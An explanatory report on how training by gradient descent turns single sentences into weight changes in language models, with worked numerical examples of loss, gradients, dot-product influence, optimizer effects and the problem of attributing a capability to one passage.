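# How training by gradient descent learns from single sentences, and whether a sentence's contribution to a capability can be measured

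## How a language model is trained on text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The program's behaviour depends on its weights, which are a long list of adjustable numbers. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about one billion weights, and Beam, a large model that the company Reflection describes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501.3 billion. Developers start the weights at random values and then run gradient descent, a procedure that changes them slightly, many thousands of times, so that the model predicts a large collection of text better.

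Since every one of those changes depends on the text, one can ask how much a particular piece of text, even a single sentence, affected the model. The answer matters in practice because developers choose which text to keep and which to repeat, and disputes over copyright and privacy can depend on whether a given document had a lasting effect on a model.

### Tokens and loss

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, according to the settings in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study that trained the model further. Simple words usually take one token, and names often take several. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) assembled 3.90 trillion tokens of text for the first and longest stage of OLMo 2's training. That text contains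 3.48 trillion words, or about 1.1 tokens per word on average.

At each position, training compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A lower loss is better. For example, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes an experiment on invented biographies, which include the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." If a model spreads its probability evenly over the twelve months after "was born on", and each month is one token, October has a probability of 1/12 and the loss at that token is ln 12, about 2.48 nats. If later training raises the probability to one half, the loss falls to 0.69 nats. The difference, 1.79 nats, is the natural logarithm of 6, the factor by which the probability grew.

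A model with fresh random weights does far worse. Assigning equal probability to every token in OLMo 2 1B's vocabulary gives a loss of ln 100,278, or about 11.5 nats per token. In this report, a passage is any stretch of training text from a sentence to several paragraphs. Researchers usually give a passage's loss as the average over its tokens. A drop of 0.02 nats in that average means that the probability of the actual next token typically rose by about 2 percent of its previous value.

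### From loss to a change in the weights

The gradient lists, for each weight, how much and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased by a tiny amount. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers vary the learning rate over a run. Walsh and colleagues started OLMo 2 with random weights in a narrow range around zero, raised the learning rate from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 updates, and then lowered it along a cosine curve. In a second, shorter stage, called mid-training, they lowered it linearly to zero. The same sentence can therefore move the weights far more at one point in a run than at another.

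The training program computes gradients for a batch of texts, averages them, and uses the average to update the weights once, rather than updating them after each sentence or document. At intervals it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that researchers can later study the model as it was at that point in training.

One complete run through the training text is called a pass, or epoch. Large training runs rarely make a whole number of passes. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, an average of 1.73 passes. The rate varied by type of text, from 2.32 passes for code to 1.51 for English web pages and 0.71 for web pages in other languages, so training left out some of the pages in other languages.

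A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights even if they use the same text. The Allen Institute released three mid-training runs of OLMo 2 1B, each with a different seed, and the runs with seeds 42 and 42069 use the same data in a different order. With a published seed, outsiders can rebuild the exact sequence of text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* to repeat the seed-42 run with their own documents in chosen places.

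### Where a sentence sits

Developers commonly join all documents end to end, put a special token after each to mark where it stops, and cut the resulting stream into windows of equal length. No unit in this procedure corresponds to a sentence. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual practice, adopted for efficiency because it leaves no part of a window unused. It also splits long works across windows. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) calculates that a model with windows of 8,192 tokens receives *Moby-Dick* as 35 fragments.

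A sentence is a span of tokens in a window, and the loss at each token depends on the tokens before it in that window. The date in Anya Briar Forger's biography is hard to predict if nothing earlier in the window is about her, and easy to predict if the previous paragraph contains it. Cutting a document between windows can remove context that a prediction needs. Ding and colleagues give the example of an announcement that a conference, ICML 2024, takes place from July 21 to 27 in Vienna. If the cut falls between the dates and the venue, the second window contains the venue but not the name of the conference, so the model can't learn from that window where the conference is held.

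The effect of cutting documents can also be worked out for a toy language of zeros and ones, in which the first symbol is a coin flip and every later symbol repeats it with a fixed probability above one half. A model trained on sequences without the first symbol predicts worse than one trained on whole sequences, even with unlimited data. The gap closes as the model sees more symbols, and closes faster when later symbols are more likely to match the first. In real training runs, with models of 7 and 13 billion weights, a packing method that kept documents whole wherever they fitted into a window improved reading comprehension by 4.7 percent relative to the usual cutting. So the text around a sentence affects what a model learns from it, though the experiment compared whole methods of preparing text and did not measure the effect for any one sentence.

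The text around a sentence may come from another document. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on models of patient records, points out that standard attention lets a token draw on unrelated text in the same window. Some developers block this. A sentence is also context for whatever follows it in the window, so removing it would change the loss on later tokens, and therefore the gradient.

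### How small a sentence is

OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, an example that later sections return to, shows how small a share of the training text one sentence is. Each update uses 512 windows of 4,096 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total, roughly seven copies of *Moby-Dick*. A sentence of 25 tokens, or about 22 words, is about one part in 84,000 of the text in an update. The whole stage has 23,852 updates and about 50 billion tokens, so the sentence is one part in two billion of it. Mid-training follows a first stage of 4 trillion tokens.

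Larger models use larger batches. According to the settings in *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7-billion-weight version of the Allen Institute's next model averages over about 4.2 million tokens per update in its main stage. This halves the sentence's share. Beam's warm-up used 178.53 billion tokens over 3,547 updates, or about 50 million per update, so a 25-token sentence made up one part in two million.

These are shares of the text. A sentence's share of the change in the weights can be larger or smaller than its share of the text, because tokens the model already predicts well produce little gradient and surprising ones produce more.

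### Predicting, recalling, being able

People who say that a model "learned" a sentence may mean that it now predicts the sentence better, that it can recall the fact the sentence states, or that it has gained an ability that applies beyond the sentence. The experiments show that one of these can occur without another, though evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the biographies word for word but answered almost none of the questions correctly. For example, a model gave "October" a high probability after "Anya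 Briar Forger was born on" but answered "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" incorrectly. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies in different wording.

Accuracy also rose, without any rewording, when Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from the start on the biographies mixed with questions about half of the people. The models then answered 86.6 percent of the questions about everyone else. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for 10,000 invented people, with training on statements and questions together beating training on one and then the other by more than 38 percentage points. This matters for any attempt to credit a sentence, because whether a model can recall Anya's birthday depends both on the sentence that states it and on passages that never mention her, from which the model learned how questions relate to biographies.

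Much larger models show the same gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts when they answered directly. When they could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that training on a passage had no effect on the model.

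A capability is success on a class of tasks, including tasks whose answers are not in the training text. A modest example is telling which of two people is older when no training document compares them. Capability and recall are not sharply separated. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, places repeating a fact from the training data at one end of a range, imitating a person's style further along, and writing a new story further still. It states that there is no clear line between memorization and generalization.

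Measurement gets harder along the same range. Loss on a passage is continuous, so it can reflect a tiny change in the model. A score based on right and wrong answers may not change at all, because a model that gives its most probable answer will keep giving it until another becomes more probable. A test is also only a sample of a capability, and Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a benchmark score captures one facet of a capability and does not define it.

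### Three meanings of "contribution"

A passage's contribution is the difference it makes to a stated measure, compared with a stated alternative. The measure might be the loss on a text, the answer to a question or the score on a test. Much of the confusion arises because at least three alternatives are in use.

One way to measure a passage's contribution is removal, which means training the model with the passage, training it again from the beginning without it, and comparing the results. Matlin and colleagues write this as f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where f is the measure being compared, θ is the weights after ordinary training, and θ₋z is the weights after training without the passage z. The comparison has to account for the randomness of training, since a single pair of runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the passage.

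A passage's contribution can also be measured by slightly changing how much it counts in training. If the passage counts 1 + ε times instead of once, and θ_ε denotes the resulting model parameters, the slope ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0 is the rate at which the measure f changes as ε moves away from zero. Removing the passage corresponds to moving from ε = 0 to ε = −1. If f changed in a straight line, the effect of removal would be the slope with its sign reversed. This is nearly true for simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found a close match between the predicted and actual effects of removal for a logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, that classified handwritten digits.

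For neural networks, influence function estimates often match the results of retraining poorly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced much of the discrepancy to the fact that the two methods measure different things. A standard logistic regression has one best setting of its weights, and training finds it from any starting point. A neural network has many good settings, and the one it reaches depends on where training began, so retraining from scratch can produce quite different weights from a small adjustment of the finished model. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If training then resumes without the passage, the model keeps learning from the rest of the text, and much of the resulting change has nothing to do with the passage.

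In the remaining sense, a passage's contribution is the change that results from training an existing model on it. That change depends on the model's state. Matlin and colleagues treat the value of a change in data as conditional on the checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and how much training is left. Text that once helped to form an ability may add nothing to a model that already has it. The value of a passage may also increase during training, as the model learns what the passage presupposes.

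Different ways of measuring a passage's contribution can give very different answers. Suppose that five passages in the training text state Anya's birthday, and that any two of them are enough for the model to recall it. Removing one passage doesn't affect recall, so by that measure each contributed zero, even though the model could not recall the birthday if all five were removed. Adding one passage to a checkpoint trained on only one of the others would enable it to recall the birthday. Adding it to the finished model would not affect recall, but giving it slightly more weight might still measurably lower the loss on a sentence stating the birthday.

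Training a model without the passage also requires choosing what text to use in its place, because the length of the run is fixed. Banaei and colleagues replaced official text with their inserted documents, so that both models processed the same number of tokens. The run with the inserted documents therefore also lacks the official text they replaced.

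## How one sentence changes the weights

Any lasting effect of a sentence starts with a single update on it, whose effect is simple enough to work out by hand. The update starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the text, and a backward pass, in which the training program computes the gradient.

### From a prediction error to a weight change

Most of the weights in a language model belong to linear layers. At each token position, a linear layer takes in a list of numbers, the activation, and multiplies it by a table of weights to get another list. Later layers process that list, and the last one turns it into predictions. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order. For each number in a layer's output, it computes the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. These rates form the error signal at the layer's output.

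Each weight links one number in the input to one number in the output. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for that weight is the input number times the error signal at the output number. The table of all these products is the outer product of the two lists, δ ⊗ a for an error signal δ and an activation a. Every token position adds one outer product, and the sentence's gradient for the layer is their sum:

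∇W = δ₁ ⊗ a₁ + δ₂ ⊗ a₂ + … + δₙ ⊗ aₙ

A layer may have millions of weights, but a text of n tokens can change it in at most n independent patterns. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues proved this in *Backward Lens* (2024) and checked it on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B with 100 short prompts. In almost every layer, the number of independent patterns equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 percent of the time. The last feed-forward layer had only one pattern, because the experiment computed a loss only for the final token of each prompt, whereas ordinary training computes a loss at every position.

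The final layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The model converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. With the loss that language models use, the error signal for each token is its predicted probability minus the actual outcome, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

### Two updates worked out

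For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, when the third is correct. The activation entering the final layer is (1, 2), the learning rate is 0.1, and only the final layer changes. Each token has two weights in this layer, one for each number in the activation. The update subtracts 0.1 × the token's error × that number from each weight.

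| Token | Probability | Error | Change in its two weights | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.07, −0.14 | −0.35 | 0.59 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.02, −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| Third (correct) | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.09, +0.18 | +0.45 | 0.19 |

Multiplying the weight changes by the same activation gives the change in each token's score. For the third token, the change is 0.09 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 = 0.45. The second token becomes slightly more probable even though its score fell, because the first token's score fell further.

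A second update on the same text starts from the new probabilities. The error on the correct token is now −0.81, so the token's score rises by only 0.41, and its probability goes from 0.19 to 0.31. The loss falls by 0.64 nats in the first update (from 2.30 to 1.67) and by 0.49 in the second (to 1.18). The probability, however, rises more in the second update, which is one reason researchers need to state which measure they used when they report the effect of an extra exposure.

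Tokens that the model already predicts well barely change the weights. If the three probabilities had been 0.007, 0.003 and 0.99, the correct token's score would have risen by 0.005 instead of 0.45. Its loss would have fallen by about 0.00008 nats, roughly 8,000 times less than in the first update above. The difference is so large because a smaller error both shrinks the weight change and makes the loss less sensitive to that change.

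The errors on the wrong tokens always add up to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so the entire error signal shrinks with 1 − p in every layer of the network. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that this can hide the tokens that state a fact if the model has already learned them well when the gradient is computed. The same difficulty arose in *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German definite articles. Models often predicted the correct article so confidently that its gradient was close to zero, so the experimenters used the gradients of incorrect articles instead.

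Some kinds of word stay hard to predict for longer than others. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights on 2.37 million tokens of Wikipedia text. After training, the model still assigned a probability of 0.1 or less to 54 percent of those tokens. The share was 86 percent for verbs and 20 percent for punctuation marks. At that stage, a sentence's verb usually produces a much larger error than its full stop.

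### How a sentence affects text it does not contain

The weights that changed in the worked example are also used to make predictions in other contexts. Suppose a context in an unrelated document reaches the final layer with activation (2, 1). The first update changes its score for the third token by 0.09 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.36, which is 80 percent of the 0.45 change in the original context. The other two scores also change 80 percent as much as they did in the original context. For a context with activation (2, −1), the sum is 0.18 − 0.18 = 0, and no score changes.

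These percentages come from the dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results. The dot product of (1, 2) with itself is 5, with (2, 1) is 4, and with (2, −1) is 0. With (−2, 0) it is −2, so a context with that activation would get 40 percent of the change, with the sign reversed. A sentence therefore affects other text to the extent that the model represents their contexts similarly, whether or not they share words.

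The same reasoning covers all the weights at once. Let θ be the weights, η the learning rate, and g_s and g_q the gradients of the loss on a sentence s and a question q. One step on the sentence gives new weights θ′ = θ − ηg_s. For a small change in the weights, the loss on the question changes by its gradient times that change:

L_q(θ′) − L_q(θ) ≈ g_q · (θ′ − θ) = −η g_q · g_s

Training on the sentence lowers the loss on the question if the two gradients point in similar directions, raises it if they point in opposing directions, and has no effect, to this level of accuracy, if they are perpendicular. The error in the approximation is proportional to η², so halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter. *GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting training data, applies this rule to the individual steps of worked solutions and divides out the lengths of the gradients to compare only their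 directions.

For a linear layer, the dot product of two outer products splits into two factors:

(δ ⊗ a) · (δ′ ⊗ a′) = (δ · δ′) × (a · a′)

The sentence helps with the question at this layer if their activations have a positive dot product and their errors do too. Suppose the context with activation (2, 1) started with the same probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that its correct token is also the third. The errors have a dot product of 1.34, so the rule predicts that its loss falls by 0.1 × 1.34 × 4, or 0.54 nats. The exact fall is 0.51 nats. If the first token is correct in that context instead, the errors have a dot product of −0.26, and the rule predicts a rise of 0.10 nats, compared with an exact rise of 0.13. Training on a sentence can therefore worsen predictions in the contexts most similar to its own if a different token comes next.

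In a full model, the dot product sums such terms over every layer and every pair of token positions. Training may change the model's output in a context even when the update to the final layer has no effect there, because updates to earlier layers alter the activation that reaches the final layer.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) illustrates the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 raises the probability the network assigns to the label "4" for other images of 4s. It also raises that probability for images of 9s, because the two digits look alike, but barely changes the predictions for images of 0s.

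Training on a factual statement can also make a language model more likely to produce the statement's negation, because the two sentences resemble each other. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) compared the gradients of factual statements and their negations, and found that the two mostly pointed in similar directions, across models of different sizes and designs. By the dot-product rule, a step that makes the model more likely to complete "was born in" with a certain city will also tend to make it more likely to complete "was not born in" with that city, even though a reader would infer from the training sentence that the second statement is false.

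### What the rest of the batch does

Real training averages gradients over a batch, which divides a sentence's gradient by the number of tokens in the batch, about 2.1 million in OLMo 2 1B's mid-training. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the rise of 0.45 in the correct token's score would shrink to about 0.0000002.

To first order, the rule otherwise still holds when gradients are averaged over a batch. If the batch has B tokens and g_s is now the sum of the gradients over the sentence's tokens, the sentence changes the loss on a question by about −(η/B) g_q · g_s, and the contributions of all the sentences in the batch add up to the total change. But measuring the loss before and after the update gives only the total, which may be an increase even if the sentence's own contribution was a decrease.

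Gradient clipping guards against sudden large steps. If the length of the averaged gradient exceeds a fixed limit, the program scales the gradient down to that limit. With a limit of 1 and a gradient of length 4, every sentence in the batch has a quarter of the effect it would otherwise have had. Clipping doesn't change the direction of a sentence's own gradient, but it makes the size of the sentence's effect depend on the rest of the batch. A sentence with a very large gradient can trigger clipping and so weaken the effect of the other sentences.

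### What the Adam optimizer does

Most developers of language models use some version of the optimizer Adam, which alters the rule more deeply. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the gradient's square, v. The change in a weight is −η m / √v, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the other text in training has already determined v, the dot-product rule still holds as long as we divide each weight's term in the dot product by that weight's √v before adding the terms.

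Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which gives the most influence to weights that rarely receive large ones. This can reverse a sentence's effect on the loss for a question. Suppose a model has two weights, the sentence's gradient is (0.01, 0.01) and the question's is (0.01, −0.02). Their dot product is −0.0001, so plain gradient descent on the sentence would slightly raise the loss on the question. Now suppose recent gradients were typically about 0.001 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. After the division, the two terms of the dot product are +0.1 and −0.002, so the same sentence lowers the loss on the question.

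The optimizer also spreads a sentence's effect over many updates. With the common setting of 0.9 for the first running average, 10 percent of a batch's gradient enters the current update, 9 percent enters the next and 8.1 percent the one after. It takes seven updates for half of the gradient to reach the weights. A checkpoint saved right after the batch therefore contains only a small part of the sentence's eventual effect.

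Adam divides each weight's gradient by a different number, so the change in a layer is no longer a sum of one outer product per token. Katz and colleagues, who used plain gradient descent in their experiments, list this as a limitation of their analysis.

### What the surrounding text does

Even before the optimizer is applied, a sentence has no single gradient, because its gradient depends on the text earlier in the window. Attention carries information from that text into the activations at the sentence's tokens, and the earlier text also changes the model's prediction errors. For example, if a model gives October a probability of 1/12 after "Anya Briar Forger was born on", the error for that token is −0.92. If an earlier paragraph gives her birthday and the model uses it, the probability might be 0.95 and the error −0.05. The sentence then has little effect on whether the model can recall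 the date without that paragraph, and part of the remaining gradient trains the model to attend to the paragraph.

In the backward pass, errors from predicting text later in the window also flow back through attention to the positions of the sentence's tokens and add to the outer products there. The sentence's own errors flow back to earlier text in the same way. The gradient of the loss on the sentence therefore differs from the gradient contributed at the sentence's positions.

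Yu and colleagues caution that the part of a gradient belonging to one token does not measure the effect of deleting that token. Deleting it would also change the activations at every later position. The same caution applies to a whole sentence inside a document.

### A trained layer as a sum of its past errors

If each update adds outer products to a layer, the finished layer is the sum of all of them plus the weights it started with. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply this observation, which goes back to work on simple networks in the 1960s, to modern ones. They write the layer's weights as

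W = W₀ + e₁ ⊗ x₁ + e₂ ⊗ x₂ + … + e_T ⊗ x_T

where W₀ is the table of starting weights, x_t is an activation that entered the layer during training, and e_t is the error signal at that moment times minus the learning rate. For a new activation x, the layer's output is then W₀x plus every past e_t multiplied by the dot product of x_t and x. A layer therefore behaves exactly as if it held a record of every training position, and responded to new text by looking up the positions with similar activations. An activation perpendicular to all of them would get the output of the untrained layer.

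Irie and colleagues kept such a record for small networks. For a network trained to classify handwritten digits with 3,000 updates on batches of 128 images, the record had 384,000 entries per layer. They added up the dot products for each digit and checked whether the digit with the highest total matched the network's choice. It did for 75 percent of correctly classified images at the first layer and 85 percent at the last, compared with 50 and 60 percent of misclassified images. The match is imperfect partly because the totals leave out the error signals, which determine what each stored entry adds to the output.

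They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. One test sentence, about a warship, began "Her principal role was". The entries with the highest dot products for this sentence came from articles about other warships, at phrases such as "Her main battery guns" and "Her secondary armament". A sentence about the singer Nina Simone, beginning "Her first hit song", has much the same grammar but did not score highly. A few examples can't establish how the model works in general, but these fit the idea that a sentence has the most effect in contexts that share both its form and its subject.

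A network can forget what it learned even though every entry stays in this record. Irie and colleagues trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent. The entries for digits were still in the sum, but entries for clothing also had high dot products with images of digits and outweighed them. In one case, a clear image of a 1 activated many entries for dresses, which had the same label as the digit 3, so the network classified it as a 3. Many developers of language models also shrink all weights slightly at every update, a practice known as weight decay, which makes older entries fade.

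The record would be impractical for a large model. For OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, it would have about 50 billion entries for each linear layer. With Adam, the entries also would not be simple outer products.

The entries also depend on one another, which is a more basic difficulty. In the worked example, the second exposure raised the correct token's score by 0.41, which is also its entry in the record. Without the first exposure, the second would have started from a larger error and raised the score by 0.45. So although the sum accounts exactly for how the weights came about, subtracting a sentence's entries from it doesn't give the result of training without that sentence.

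Li and colleagues use a related formula for the final layer alone, which applies to a model trained to full convergence under a penalty on large weights. The starting weights then drop out, and each token's weights are a constant times the sum, over training positions, of (outcome − final probability) × activation. A position pushes a token's score up if the token came next but the model still gives it a low probability, and holds the score down if the model gives the token a high probability but something else came next.

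To test this, Li and colleagues took the ten largest terms for the token "hens", five that pushed it up and five that held it down, and subtracted each group separately from the weights. Removing the five that pushed it up raised the loss where "hens" came next from 0.24 to 16.73, but raised the average loss over all the training text only from 3.28 to 3.35. Removing the five that held it down cut the loss at "hens" to zero but raised the average loss to 4.75, presumably because the model now predicted "hens" in many places where it did not occur. So passages that never contain a word can be essential to using it correctly.

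The well-predicted tokens are useful in training even though they barely figure in this sum. When Li and colleagues retrained the whole model without them, its loss on new text rose from 5.08 to 6.57. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random raised it only to 5.47. They conclude that these tokens matter for the earlier layers, where the model builds its representation of the context. Another part of the explanation may be that the model predicted these tokens poorly early in training, so they produced large gradients then, which a formula based on the final probabilities leaves out.

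### Reading a gradient as words

We can also use the outer products to see what an update writes into a layer. Katz and colleagues studied the feed-forward blocks, pairs of linear layers in which, according to a growing body of research, models store much of their factual knowledge. They multiplied the vectors that make up a gradient by the matrix that the model uses to score its vocabulary, and looked at which tokens scored highest and lowest.

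The gradient of the block's first layer is a combination of the activations that entered it. An update adds copies of these activations to the layer's weights or subtracts them, so the block later responds more strongly or more weakly to similar input. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint. The gradient of the second layer is a combination of error signals, which contain the vector for the correct token. An update moves the block's output towards that vector, an effect they call the shift.

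The correct token appears there because of the error signal that the final layer passes down. The formulas in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) show that this signal is the sum of all the tokens' output vectors, each multiplied by that token's error. The correct token's error is negative and often the largest in magnitude, so a step against the gradient moves the activation towards that token's output vector and away from those of the tokens to which the model had given high probability.

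In one test, Katz and colleagues computed the gradient for teaching a small GPT-2 model to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". In most layers, the error signals translated to "Paris" or to related words such as "Macron". In the larger GPT-2 XL, the error signals were strongest at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers. Most other tokens had almost no effect. When a sentence states a fact, most of the change in these blocks may therefore come from the subject's name and the last token before the answer.

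To test the shift, they skipped the backward pass and added the target token's vector to one layer, in proportion to the activation at the last token. On 1,000 invented facts, this worked about as well as the leading model-editing methods when they repeated the edited prompt, but worse than one of them, ROME, when they rephrased it. The edit was enough for the model to predict the original sentence, but the model gave the answer less often in other wordings.

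### Following predictions through fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland turned the dot-product rule into a way of following a model's answers during fine-tuning, when developers continue to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They split the change in the model's log-probabilities after one update into three factors:

change in log-probabilities = −η A K G + a remainder of order η²

G is the error on the text in the update. K measures how similar the model's gradients are for that text and for the text under observation. A accounts for the requirement that probabilities add up to one. In the worked example, G is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and K is 5 for the same context and 4 for the one with activation (2, 1). At the original context, the scores change by −0.35, −0.10 and +0.45. The average of these changes, weighted by the old probabilities, is −0.22. Subtracting it from +0.45 gives a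 predicted change of +0.67 in the log-probability of the correct token, close to the actual rise of 0.64.

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. After every 25 updates of four examples each, they measured the probability of various answers to 500 of the questions. The trained answers became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions, which the models were not trained on, became more likely at first and then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that training on an answer also makes similar answers more likely, but this effect weakens as the error on the trained answer shrinks, while training continues to shift probability to that answer from all others.

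By contrast, the probability that a model would answer a question with the training set's answer to a different question kept rising. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain one kind of false statement after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with facts that belong to another. The measurements are averages over 500 questions, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for any claim about a single answer.

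Training that makes a text less likely also has side effects. Reversing the step in the worked example lowers the third token from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises the first from 0.70 to 0.78. The second falls from 0.20 to 0.17, although the step was not meant to lower it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They found it in a method that trains models to prefer one answer over another. Nearly all the answers they tracked became less likely, and the probability moved to the continuations that were already most likely.

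### Where the linear picture fails

The dot-product rule treats the loss as a straight line in the weights, so it fails for large steps. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, it predicts that the first update in the worked example lowers the loss by 6.7 nats. The loss starts at only 2.30 nats and can't go below zero, and the actual drop is 2.29 nats.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* tested the straight-line prediction on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights. It made single updates on 100 factual statements and compared the predicted change in the correct token's score with the actual change. The two agreed closely up to a learning rate of 0.01 and diverged at 0.1. The limit will be different in other settings, because the size of a step depends on the gradient as well as the learning rate. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) followed individual data points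 through training and found that adding a term for the curvature of the loss made little difference. One sentence in an ordinary batch moves the weights very little, so the straight-line prediction should be a good guide to the sentence's immediate effect, once one allows for clipping and the optimizer.

The effect of longer stretches of training is harder to predict, because each update changes the gradients the next one uses. In the worked example, doubling the first update's predicted effect gives a drop of 1.34 nats over two updates, but the actual drop is 1.12. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accepts that curvature can matter in the long run and limits the claim to single steps and short periods. Ren's analysis of longer periods assumes that the relative similarity between texts stays fairly stable, which is more plausible in fine-tuning with a low learning rate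 than in training from random weights. A model trained from random weights may represent two contexts as unrelated early on and as nearly the same later, so a sentence that has no effect on a question at one checkpoint may have a strong effect at another. Attribution scores that rely on gradients from a single checkpoint, such as the finished model, can miss this change.

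## Why one sentence can count for more than a chapter

By the dot-product rule, a text's effect on a question depends on the direction of its gradient as well as on the amount of text. A chapter of 8,000 tokens, which fills about two windows in OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, is 400 times as long as a sentence of 20. The sentence can still have more effect if it moves the weights in the right direction while the chapter's tokens push them in many different directions.

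The claim needs a measure and a state of the model before it can be true or false. Matlin and colleagues write the value of a change in the training data as Δ_f(a | θ_t, w, B_t), where a is the change, f the measure, θ_t the weights at the current checkpoint, w the mix of other text and B_t the amount of training left. In that notation, the claim is that for some measures and some checkpoints

Δ_f(add the sentence | θ_t, w, B_t) > Δ_f(add the chapter | θ_t, w, B_t)

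Here higher values of f are better, and the chapter neither contains the sentence nor states the same thing. The inequality compares total effects, so a sentence that is more useful per token could still have a far smaller effect than the chapter because it has so few tokens. The inequality also applies to only one measure at a time. The sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" may help more than a chapter about whaling with questions about Anya's birthday, but less with almost everything else.

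### When a sentence can have a large effect

A sentence can contribute much only if the model does not already predict it well. Once the model has learned Anya's birthday, for example, another update on the sentence stating it barely changes the weights.

The sentence must also be learnable at that point in training. A model may predict a sentence badly because the text is noise, such as a garbled table, and then the update does not help it with any other text. Or the sentence may depend on something the model has not yet learned. A model with no useful representation of division will predict a theorem about prime numbers badly, but the update may do little for later questions about primes.

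A large update helps only if it changes the weights in the direction the task requires. A sentence about Anya's employer may be as surprising as the one about her birthday, yet its gradient may have a dot product near zero with the gradient from a question about her age. Even a sentence that states the answer can fail to help. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned biographies in a single wording and could not answer questions about them.

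The sentence's point must not appear elsewhere in the training text. If it does, removing the sentence may change nothing, as with the five passages about Anya's birthday. Sentences about obscure facts meet this condition much more often than sentences about famous facts.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A token's alignment is the dot product of its gradient with the question's gradient. To first order, a text's effect is proportional to the sum of its tokens' alignments.

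Suppose each of the sentence's 20 tokens has an alignment of 1.0, for a total of 20, while the alignments of the chapter's 8,000 tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the chapter's alignments are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √8,000, or about 4.5. The chapter is then as likely to harm the model's answer as to improve it, and its effect will almost never be as large as the sentence's.

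The chapter can count for more than the sentence if its tokens have a small but steady alignment. If they average 0.01, their total is 80, four times the sentence's, although the average token in the chapter has only a hundredth of the alignment of one in the sentence.

| Text (invented numbers) | Tokens | Average alignment | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Chapter with no steady alignment | 8,000 | 0 | 0 ± 4.5 |
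| Chapter at the break-even point | 8,000 | 0.0025 | 20 ± 4.5 |
| Chapter with a weak steady alignment | 8,000 | 0.01 | 80 ± 4.5 |

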